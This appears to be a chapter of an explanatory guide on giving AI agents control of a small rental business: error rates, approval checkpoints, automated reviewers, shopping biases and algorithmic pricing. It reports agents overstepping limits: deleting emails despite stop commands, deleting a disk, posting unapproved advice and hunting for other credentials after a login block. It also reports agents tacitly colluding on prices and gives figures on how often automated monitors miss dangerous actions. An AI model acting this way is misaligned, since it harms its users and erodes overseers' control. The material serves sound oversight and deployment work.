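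The study of 15 models came out in February 2026, before the strongest current models, so its finding about slow progress may not hold for them. Average success has kept rising. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

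This is a huge improvement in a year, but the best of these agents still falls short of a professional on more than half the projects. These results can't be applied directly to the rental business. Moving a booking is far easier than most paid freelance work, so the agent should succeed much more often than 41% of the time. But a client can reject a poor design, whereas the rental agent's mistakes take effect immediately. The index also measures only the quality of the work, not the damage an agent might do along the way.

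### How small error rates add up

Long jobs require a very low error rate at each step. Suppose a burst pipe forces the rental agent to rearrange a week of stays, which takes 50 steps, and it gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, the chances multiply, as with repeated attacks, so the chance of completing the job without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. To raise that to 99%, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.98% of the time, or make about one error in 5,000 steps.

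The same calculation works for a series of separate tasks. An agent that handles each request correctly 90% of the time has about a 43% chance of handling eight in a row without an error. With eight requests a week, it would make a mistake in most weeks, though owners who see a 90% success rate in an advertisement might think of it as a good exam mark.

Both results assume that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Real agents depart from these assumptions in ways that can make failure more or less likely. An agent sees the result of each step, so it may notice that it has entered the wrong date and change it. If it corrects half of its errors, its effective success rate is 99.5% per step, and the chance of finishing the 50-step job correctly rises to about 78%. Such corrections help with a draft or a calendar entry, but not much with an email that a guest has already read.

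An error can also make the next one more likely. Abdelwahab observes that a person who realises they have made a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make matters worse. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that repair computer systems, where one wrong decision leads to further actions based on it. At PocketOS, the agent ran into a small login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a disk. When runs last for days, errors have more time to build on each other.

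Finally, the same cause can produce the same error repeatedly. If the agent misunderstands the cancellation policy, it will get every cancellation of a certain type wrong until someone notices, rather than a random one in ten. As with repeated injection attempts, this makes a series with no errors more likely than the formula gives. But it also means that errors occur in clusters, so eight guests may receive the same wrong refund before the owners hear from the first of them.

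### Measuring the rental agent

The rental owners can count their agent's runs, unlike the people who collect incidents. They could take 30 past requests whose right answers they know, copy the bookings database, and have the agent handle each request five times on the copy with outgoing mail switched off. This would show how often it succeeds on average and whether it fails at particular kinds of request. They should include awkward cases, such as a guest who changes her mind twice in one email. Their own requests are a better guide than a published ranking because rankings change with the choice of tasks and judge, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out.

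Anyone estimating how often an agent fails also needs to check what it did along the way, not only its final answer. An agent might move a guest's booking correctly but also open six other guests' records. If it reports that it told the cleaner about the change, someone should look for the message.

A small test can't rule out rare errors. If an agent handles 100 independent requests without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, since an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of a perfect result. The upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests, provided the agent makes no mistakes. Showing that errors occur less than once in 1,000 requests would therefore take about 3,000 requests in a row without a mistake. At ten requests a week, that is nearly six years, and the provider will have replaced the model many times by then.

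The owners can therefore find out in an afternoon whether the agent often confuses dates, but not whether it will one day delete the bookings database. They have to judge that risk by checking whether the agent's login would let it delete the database.

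## Choosing where a person must approve and which limits work without one

No practical test can rule out a rare, expensive mistake, so the rental owners have to decide which of the agent's actions need their approval. Each request takes some of their attention, and people who get many requests soon stop reading them. The owners will probably be safer if they require approval for a few well-chosen actions and set limits that still apply when they are both asleep.

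### Sorting the agent's actions

An owner can sort the agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them, how much they could cost and whom they would affect.

Undoing an action often takes more than restoring the data. The owners of a rental flat can put a cancelled booking back into the database in a minute, but the guest may already have rented another flat. The owners need to ask how long they have before the harm becomes permanent, and whether they would notice the cancellation in that time.

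The harm from the worst plausible mistake matters more than the harm from the usual one. Most wrong refunds might be for $50, but an agent that can refund any amount could return the price of a two-week stay. Deleting 5,000 old emails might also matter even though deleting one hardly does, so some checkpoints should depend on how often the agent repeats an action.

The owners may risk their own money, but their guests never agreed to the arrangement. So an action that could leave a family without a flat at midnight needs a person's approval, even if the owners would lose little.

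With illustrative figures, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can the owners undo it? | Worst plausible cost | Who is affected | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up dates, drafting a reply | Yes | None | Nobody | Never |
| Telling a guest where to park | They can send a correction | $50 | One guest | Never |
| Moving a cleaner's visit | Until the cleaner sets out | $100 | The cleaner, the next guest | Within a day of the visit |
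| Giving a refund or discount | Rarely | $1,500 | The owners | Above $50 |
| Cancelling a booking | Until the guest books elsewhere | $1,500 and a bad review | The guest | Always |
| Paying someone new | Rarely | $2,000 | The owners | Always |
| Sending guests' details to a new address | No | Hard to price | The guests | Always |
| Deleting several records at once | Only from a backup | A season's bookings | Everyone | Always |

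A rough calculation helps with the cases in the middle. If an action goes wrong with probability *p* and an error costs *L*, and the person checking catches a share *c* of the errors, each check saves *c* × *p* × *L* on average. Suppose the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, the owner catches 90% of these errors, and each check takes a minute that the owner values at 50 cents. Checking a $20 refund saves about 18 cents, which is less than the minute is worth, while checking a $400 refund saves $3.60.

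This calculation treats *c* as fixed. In practice it falls as requests multiply, so each unnecessary checkpoint weakens the necessary ones.

### How people handle approval requests

Much of the public data on this comes from Anthropic, and most of that concerns Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of whole Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' own agents, all from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could examine each of those tool calls only in isolation. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading any of the material, so Claude classified it.

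As people gained experience with Claude Code, they approved fewer actions and interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Newer users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between one stop and the next.

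Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and stresses that these users don't intervene much more often. The rise in interventions might also come from harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Either way, someone has to be watching to interrupt the agent, and the rental owners want it to work while they sleep.

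In the sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true share is presumably lower. Involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex ones, where a person might have more mistakes to catch.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but nearly half of the calls came from software development. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the rental agent does all day, so its share is probably higher.

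Newer figures suggest that many approvals mean little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users accepted 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness, and users did reject 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

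Anthropic also measured attention more directly in an experiment. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

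The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so owners guarding their own bookings might do better. But low stakes can't easily explain the fall within sessions, because the stakes were the same throughout. Part of the fall may occur because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic also published these results to support replacing manual approval with its own product.

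### Twenty checks or two hundred

Suppose the rental agent takes 200 actions a week, and 20 of them, mostly cancellations, refunds and payments, account for 80% of the possible loss from its errors. If the owners check only those 20 and prevent 90% of the possible loss from them, they prevent 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the total. If they check all 200 and their attention slips, they might prevent only 50% of the total, despite reading ten times as many requests.

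Checking all 200 actions would be better only if the owners could keep their catch rate above 72%. If they catch 90% on the short list and 50% when checking everything, the short list is better only if its 20 actions account for at least 56% of the possible loss.

Both catch rates are assumptions, and 90% is very optimistic compared with the experiment. If the owners matched the testers' rate early in a session and caught 17% of the loss in the 20 actions, they would avert just under 14% of the total. If they checked all 200 actions and caught 5%, the testers' rate after many requests, they would avert 5%. The short list still averts more, but neither approach protects the business much at these rates. A short list gives the owners time to check each action properly, but it only helps much if they use that time.

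When the agent needs approval for a refund, its request should show the guest's name, the amount, what the written policy allows and the guest's original email. The software should take these details from the bookings database and the inbox, not from the agent's summary, because an agent that has misunderstood a guest's request will probably describe it wrongly too. The owners could handle approvals at two set times a day, with a phone alert only for urgent ones.

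The owners can also measure how often they catch mistakes. Once a month, one owner could slip a wrong refund in among the real requests and see whether the other approves it. The software should block this refund even if it is approved.

For a large job, such as rearranging a week of stays after a burst pipe, approving one plan is easier than approving 50 steps. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them more carefully than single commands, although some users may have changed their minds. Approving a plan gives real control only if the software then blocks any action outside the plan.

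### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on making AI systems do what people intend, connected OpenClaw to her inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation, and that it lost her instruction when it did.

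The agent began deleting emails and carried on even though Yue told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. Çıtak (2026) reports in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* that it deleted over 200 emails and that she had to go to her computer to stop it. The explanation is Yue's own, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* notes, but it is plausible.

The small inbox was a poor test because it never filled the context window, so the software didn't have to condense anything. Testers should therefore use a copy of the full inbox or database.

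Yue could have put the instruction in a file that the software reloads each time, but the model could still have failed to follow it. A login that could read mail but not delete it would have prevented the loss while still letting the agent make its suggestions.

The emergency stop had a similar weakness. A stop message in the chat works only if the software delivers it and the model follows it. If the owner instead uses a phone to cancel the agent's access at the mail provider, the agent can't delete any more mail, even if it keeps trying.

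### Bad advice that a person followed

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent reportedly posted an answer without the colleague's permission. The answer was wrong, and an employee who followed it exposed company and user data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. The exposure lasted over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, but nearly two according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

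A checkpoint before posting would have helped only if the colleague had noticed the mistake. Restricting the agent's own access would probably not have helped, because an employee took the harmful step. The employee had the authority to take it but apparently didn't realise that the advice was wrong.

The rental owners could make the same mistake without giving the agent any new permissions. If the agent tells them that a plumber has changed banks, one of them might pay the new account by hand. The owner needs to confirm the change independently of the agent, for example by calling the number on an old invoice. Asking the agent whether it is sure adds little, since it would rely on the same email.

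### Limits that need nobody's attention

Some limits work even if the owners never read a request. They include restrictions on what the agent can reach, caps on how much it can do, and ways to reverse any damage.

Least privilege applies to kinds of action as well as to accounts. The rental agent needs to read and send mail, but not to delete it. It needs to change dates in the bookings database, but not to remove the database. Some services don't offer permissions this specific, so the owners have to choose between giving the agent too much access and giving it none. They should also give the agent its own login at each service, so that they can see in the service's records which changes it made and can block it without locking themselves out.

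A sandbox protects everything outside it, such as the tax records on the same computer. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new ability has to be set up and anything that needs the internet or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. Even a perfect sandbox doesn't limit how an agent uses access it was properly given, so an agent with the login for the bookings database can still cancel every booking.

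Spending caps work well because the bank enforces them, but the bank doesn't judge whether a payment makes sense. With a limit of $2,000 a month, the rental business could still lose $6,000 if nobody looked at the statements for three months. An additional limit of $200 per payment would leave larger payments to the owners. Payment mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy, can be narrower still.

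Caps can also cover actions that don't spend money. If Yue's mail software had limited the agent to 20 deletions an hour, most of the 200 emails would still have been there when she reached the computer. The rental owners could allow two cancellations a day. A storm that closes the flat for a week would require more, but the owners would want to handle those cancellations themselves.

Delaying an action gives people time to object. The bookings software might hold refunds until the next morning, and the mail software might hold messages for ten minutes. If nobody responds, a delayed action goes ahead, whereas an action at a checkpoint waits. If both owners are on a long flight, a $40 refund can go through without them, but a cancellation should not. Delays protect people only if they look in time, and they make the agent slower, which matters to a guest locked out at ten at night.

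Backups have to be out of the agent's reach, unlike those that PocketOS's host kept with the database. The rental owners could have the bookings database copied every night to an account whose password is not on the agent's machine. They would then lose at most a day of changes if they noticed the damage right away. An error that goes unnoticed for a week will also be in that week's backups, so they should keep each copy for about a month. They should also restore one occasionally to check that it works. Backups can restore data, but they can't undo other actions, such as sending an email.

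Finally, the owners need credentials they can cancel quickly. They should keep a list on their phones of where to cancel each of the agent's logins, and practise once, because an agent could keep deleting records while they spend 20 minutes looking for the right page.

With 20 careful checks, 28% of the possible loss remained. If these limits halve that, which is a guess, 14% remains. The limits should matter most for rare disasters, such as losing the whole database, which an owner may never see in a request.

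### Automated reviewers

Another option is to have a second model approve the agent's actions. Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default on several plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, where a separate agent gives the final approval.

Anthropic describes roughly these steps:

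1. The software lets actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because programmers can inspect and reverse those.
2. For anything else, a model gives a quick yes or no on whether to block the action. It errs on the side of blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model looks again, reasons through the case and makes the final decision.
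4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. It also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, which keeps injected text away from it. Without them, though, it can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

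Its error rates depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Cases | Reviewer's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by the agents of Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% wrongly |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Ambiguous tasks in running software systems | 128 | Missed 81% |

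The first three results come from Anthropic's account of an earlier version. The 17% is the most relevant to unforced errors, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. For example, a vague request to "clean up" some work does not authorise deleting it. A rental owner who tells an agent to "sort out August" leaves similar doubt about what the agent may do.

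A person who clicks through every request blocks almost no dangerous commands that a reviewer would miss. In the experiment with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

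Outside tests have had mixed results. Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, planted attacks in records of real coding work. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it in response, though Anthropic had already seen some of the attacks in the later test. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 injection attempts on each of three Claude models using auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without a reviewer, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection comes from the models themselves.

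The 81% in the table comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which describes a test built from deliberately unclear cases. Many of the risky changes were file edits that the reviewer never examined. The figure is weak evidence about everyday use, but it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that unclear permission is the main weakness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also found gaps in one laboratory's monitoring of its own agents in 2026.

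False alarms matter as well. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 actions include ten dangerous ones. With a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, the reviewer would block about eight of these and 40 harmless ones. Five in six blocks would be mistakes, so a person checking them might start approving them without reading them too, although 48 requests are far easier to read carefully than 10,000.

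These figures all come from software work, where many dangerous commands have a recognisable form, but a refund to the wrong guest looks much like a refund to the right one. The rental owners could use a reviewer for the 180 actions they don't check themselves, provided they also give it their written policies, but it shouldn't replace their own checks on cancellations and large payments. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

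### How much control a person should keep

Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for consultation in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task if they could complete it only by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that it should guide model development from 2027.

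Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people need to be able to see what an agent is doing and step in when it matters. The experiment supports the first claim quite strongly. The second is less certain outside programming, because programmers can run tests on the result. Anthropic accepts that the shift away from approvals may be slower where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The company also has a commercial interest in longer runs, and advertises that auto mode users at business customers complete about 25% more code changes.

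The two companies disagree less than this suggests. People can keep control of an agent without approving every step, as long as they can stop it and decide the few things that matter most. The companies differ in practice on what the agent should do when it meets a limit. Microsoft's draft would have it fail the task if it could only continue by working around the limit. Anthropic's reviewer tells the agent to find a safer way without evading the block. This gets more work done, but the agent has to distinguish a safer way from an evasion.

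Agents have made this mistake before, including the one at PocketOS. Anthropic's incident log includes another agent that hit a login error and looked for other credentials.

The rental owners can choose a different rule for each kind of action. If a cleaner can't come at noon, the agent may try two o'clock without asking the owners. If the bank declines a $600 payment because of the $200 limit, the agent should stop and tell them. It could get around that limit by making three $200 payments, so the owners should have the bank limit the daily total as well.

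## Letting the agent shop and bargain

An agent can choose badly for its owner even when nobody attacks it and it stays within every limit. If the rental agent pays $78 for towels that another shop sells for $65, the card statement will look normal. To notice the loss, the owners need to know what else was available, and whether the agent would have bought the same towels if the shop had listed them in a different order.

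### From request to purchase

Suppose one of the owners asks for twelve white bath towels. The agent first decides where to look. It may use only shops that its provider has a connection to, or start with a seller because someone planted a recommendation in its memory, and so miss cheaper towels elsewhere. *Think AI found the best deal?* (Broderick, 2026) reports on a study by the firm ProductRise which suggests that Google's AI Mode doesn't always show the lowest-priced products.

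The shop then ranks its towels, and sellers can pay for a higher position. The shop also adds labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Sellers write the descriptions, so they can add a line about how many customers chose the product.

Next the agent compares the listings, but it may not open them all. Wadi and Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the models picked the lowest unit price less often when the request was vague and looking at product details had an artificial cost. An owner who wants cheap detergent should therefore ask for the lowest price per litre.

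Finally, the agent chooses a towel, and if several fit the request, the choice depends on the model's biases. The provider can influence every stage because it trains the model, writes some of its instructions and may sell advertising.

### Position, badges and wording

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out what influences an agent's choice. Each page showed eight real products from one category, such as toothpaste or washing machines, in two rows of four. The researchers generated 500 pages for each category, shuffling the products' positions, assigning badges at random, and varying prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because products received these advantages at random, their underlying quality can't explain the effects.

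They then estimated a score *U* for each product, the sum of the effects of its position, badges, price, rating and reviews. The chance that the agent picks product *j* is exp(*U*ⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to the score, and each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the price subtracted 1.623. A seller who moved up from the bottom row could therefore charge exp(1.224 / 1.623), or about 2.1, times as much and sell just as often. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move would let the seller charge only 17% more.

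The table shows what would happen to a product that each model otherwise picks 10% of the time:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured columns | Middle two | First | Third and fourth |
| With a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| With an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| With 0.1 more stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models penalized products labelled as advertising. But a seller who pays for an advertisement usually gets a better position too, and for Claude Sonnet 4 the benefit of the top row was about nine times as large as the penalty for the label. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When told to put price first, they became more sensitive to price, but some of the position effect remained.

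Sellers can also tailor their product descriptions to agents. In another test, a second AI rewrote one product's description without inventing any features. This had no clear effect in three quarters of the cases, but in the rest the product gained a lot of market share, up to 23.6 percentage points.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how large a price increase such phrases could offset. They showed models two matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, a best-seller claim with the words "chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset an increase of about 13%, or $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. A recommendation by audio experts offset about 20%. "Only a few left in stock" offset less than 2%, although GPT-4o nearly always chose the product with that phrase when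 the prices were equal. A test that only counts choices at equal prices would therefore have overstated that phrase's effect on what the model would pay.

In the same study, the best-seller claim was worth a premium of only 1.8% to the Claude Sonnet model. The model may still have responded to such claims, since its very strong reaction to price would also keep the premium small. But the size of the premium matters most to the person paying the bill. A true popularity claim can be useful information, so part of the 13% premium may be reasonable.

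### Tastes that nobody chose

Agents make different choices even when no seller tries to influence them. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same choices between New York hotels and presented every choice twice, with the order swapped. Five small models chose the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered. Among the others, the average price of the chosen room ranged from $247 a night for GPT-5.4 to $393 for Phi-4 Mini.

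The more expensive rooms tended to be better, so $393 isn't necessarily a mistake. But the models put a very high value on reviews. At $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 for one more point on a ten-point review scale, and GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, would pay about $500. In studies of people, the figures range from $0 to about $61. The amounts for models are rough because they change with the prompt. When Phi-4 Mini had to reason before answering, its figure fell from $1,020 to $147.

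More capable models chose more consistently, but they didn't lean more towards low prices or quality than less capable ones did. Owners therefore can't infer an agent's preferences from its maker or its general ability. They can replace those preferences by stating their own, for example "at least four stars, then the cheapest".

### Advertising and the provider's interests

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and Google had already put them in its AI search summaries. A provider that earns money from sellers has a reason to favour them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, after a mild nudge from the company running the chatbot, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. The experiment shows that the models would follow such instructions, but it does not show that any company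 gives them.

The same work found that a short request from the user can counter the nudge. The best of four such requests cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average for ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. A user can ask for a comparison table, for example, and an owner can make that a permanent rule for the agent. Such a request won't help if the provider leaves the better product out of the search results.

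Owners who approve each purchase may not notice that an agent's advice is biased. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people picked one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot had instructions to promote them. Adding labels and a warning to the chatbot lowered this to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent as well as promote the books, 40.7% picked a sponsored book, and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

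The readers may not have lost much, because the sponsored books were chosen at random. They were about as likely as other readers to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. But in real advertising, the seller who pays most may have the worst offer. Someone who approves purchases should therefore see the alternatives and their prices, not only the agent's argument for one of them.

In a theoretical model from *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026), an assistant can leave some shoppers worse off even when it correctly shortlists the two best products. If the price difference stands out, a shopper may switch to the cheaper product and lose more in quality than they save.

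### The first offer

Tradespeople usually give quotes, so for a burst pipe the agent has to ask several plumbers and compare their answers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated this kind of market at Microsoft. Agents acted for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searched, wrote to businesses, received offers and paid. A purchase had a fixed value to the customer if it met every requirement, and no value otherwise. The score was this value minus the price.

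Every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, which won between 60% and 100% of the time. In many cases the third offer almost never won. Answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a plumber with an instant automated reply would beat a better one who answers later. Customers' total benefit also fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

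To work around this, the owners could have the harness hold all quotes until noon and then show them to the model together, in random order. This would probably help, because the model could no longer accept one offer before seeing the rest. Waiting until noon is more practical for a repainting job than for an urgent repair such as a burst pipe.

Businesses in the study could also lie, using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and injected instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. But in some conditions Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time, so an agent that resists lies may still not compare offers.

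The marketplace results include no models newer than 2025, but a more recent test suggests that sellers' tricks still work on many models. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes nine models that went Christmas shopping 6,156 times in November 2026 or shortly before. They bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did.

### Who gets the better bargain

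Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how AI agents bargain over real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in its San Francisco office each received $100 and told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded without consulting them. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

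Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku and saved buyers $2.45, on an average price of about $20. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices.

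People hardly noticed the difference. They saw the results of all the versions and rated deals by both models as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is neutral. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest preference. The traders were also colleagues, and a company selling to strangers might take more advantage of a weak agent.

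In another bargaining experiment, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's, so the size of the disadvantage is uncertain. Most of what the rental business buys has a fixed price, but on a $600 repair it would pay roughly $12 extra by this result or $73 by the earlier one. The owners might not recognize the larger amount as unfair on their own, but a second quote would reveal it.

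### How pricing agents keep prices high

Sellers can also let agents set their prices, and these agents may keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose two neighbouring flats compete for the same guests. If both charge a high price, each earns $1,000 a week. If one cuts its price, it earns $1,400 that week, but the other then cuts too and both earn $700 from then on. Let δ be how much an agent values next week's profit compared with this week's. Keeping the price high pays if

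1,000 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1,400 + 700δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 4/7, or about 0.57. An agent that cares enough about the future therefore keeps its price high, as long as it expects the other to answer a cut. Neither has to send the other a message.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes experiments in which agents built on language models repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The agents had instructions to seek long-run profit and a record of past prices. Nobody told them to collude, yet they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small, apparently harmless changes to the instructions affected how far above that level prices rose. The agents' reasoning suggested that they avoided price cuts partly because cuts might start a price war. Simpler learning programs had already reached high prices without communicating,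 as *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts, but a language model can do so from ordinary written instructions.

Later tests show that the result depends on which agents compete. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two identical, patient agents kept prices high, while pairing different agents weakened the effect. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), prices also depended on how sellers deployed the same kind of model, and some arrangements stayed close to competitive prices. A regulator who checked only the prompts and each seller's choice of model could therefore miss the problem. These are all simulations with few sellers, so they don't show how much real customers overpay.

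Shopping platforms and sellers can also profit from the same buyer's weaknesses without coordinating. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a platform that exploits agents' preference for products listed at the top, while sellers exploit agents' response to wording. The model's parameters give position far more weight than price or quality, which fits some of the shopping experiments better than others.

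If the rental owners let an agent set their nightly rates, they would probably gain from high prices at their guests' expense. When their suppliers use pricing agents, the owners pay more. Comparing two suppliers won't help if both use similar agents, but an occasional quote from a firm that still sets its prices by hand might.

### The case for letting it shop

A biased agent usually shops in place of a busy owner, who might have ten minutes to look at two shops and buy a towel from the first page of results. The agent can compare twenty shops at any hour and ask every plumber whether the price includes parts.

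Such questions seem to help. In the simulated marketplace, even with imperfect search, the leading commercial models got better results for customers than picking at random among businesses that sold the right items, or picking the cheapest of these without checking the other requirements. When the search supplied the three best matches, two models came close to the best possible result.

Agents can also move money towards better offers. In the mock shop, all three models favoured lower prices, better ratings and more reviews, so a seller who improves a product has a fair chance of gaining customers. In Anthropic's market, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. But *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) warns that recommendations that look good can make people stop comparing for themselves, so fewer notice when the recommendations get worse.

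### Auditing a month of purchases

The rental owners can check the agent by re-running some of its purchases with payment switched off, but to do this they need a record of what the agent saw. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that the agent's own record may be the only evidence of the terms a shop displayed. The harness should therefore save each results page and final offer, which would also help if the owners later dispute a payment.

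For each purchase in the sample, they give the agent the saved listings again, several times in each of these versions:

| What the owners change | What a different choice suggests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The choice was partly chance |
| The order of the listings | Position influenced it |
| Badges and sales phrases, which they remove | The shop or seller influenced it |
| The model, using another provider's | The model's taste or its provider's interests influenced it |

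The unchanged version is needed because models don't always give the same answer. If the agent switches towels in two of five unchanged runs, two switches in five runs with the order reversed don't show that position affected its choice. None of these versions can reveal a product the agent never found, so one owner should also spend ten minutes per purchase looking elsewhere.

The owners then compare what they paid with the price, including delivery, of the cheapest product they would have accepted at the time. Suppose the agent made 30 purchases in a month for a total of $1,200. The owners check all five purchases that cost more than $100 and find that they overpaid by $36 on one. They also check five of the 25 smaller purchases, chosen at random, and find $6 of overpayment, an average of $1.20 each. This suggests about $30 of overpayment across all 25, so the month's loss is around $66,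 or 5.5% of spending. Because five purchases are a small sample, the true figure for the smaller purchases could easily be $10 or $60.

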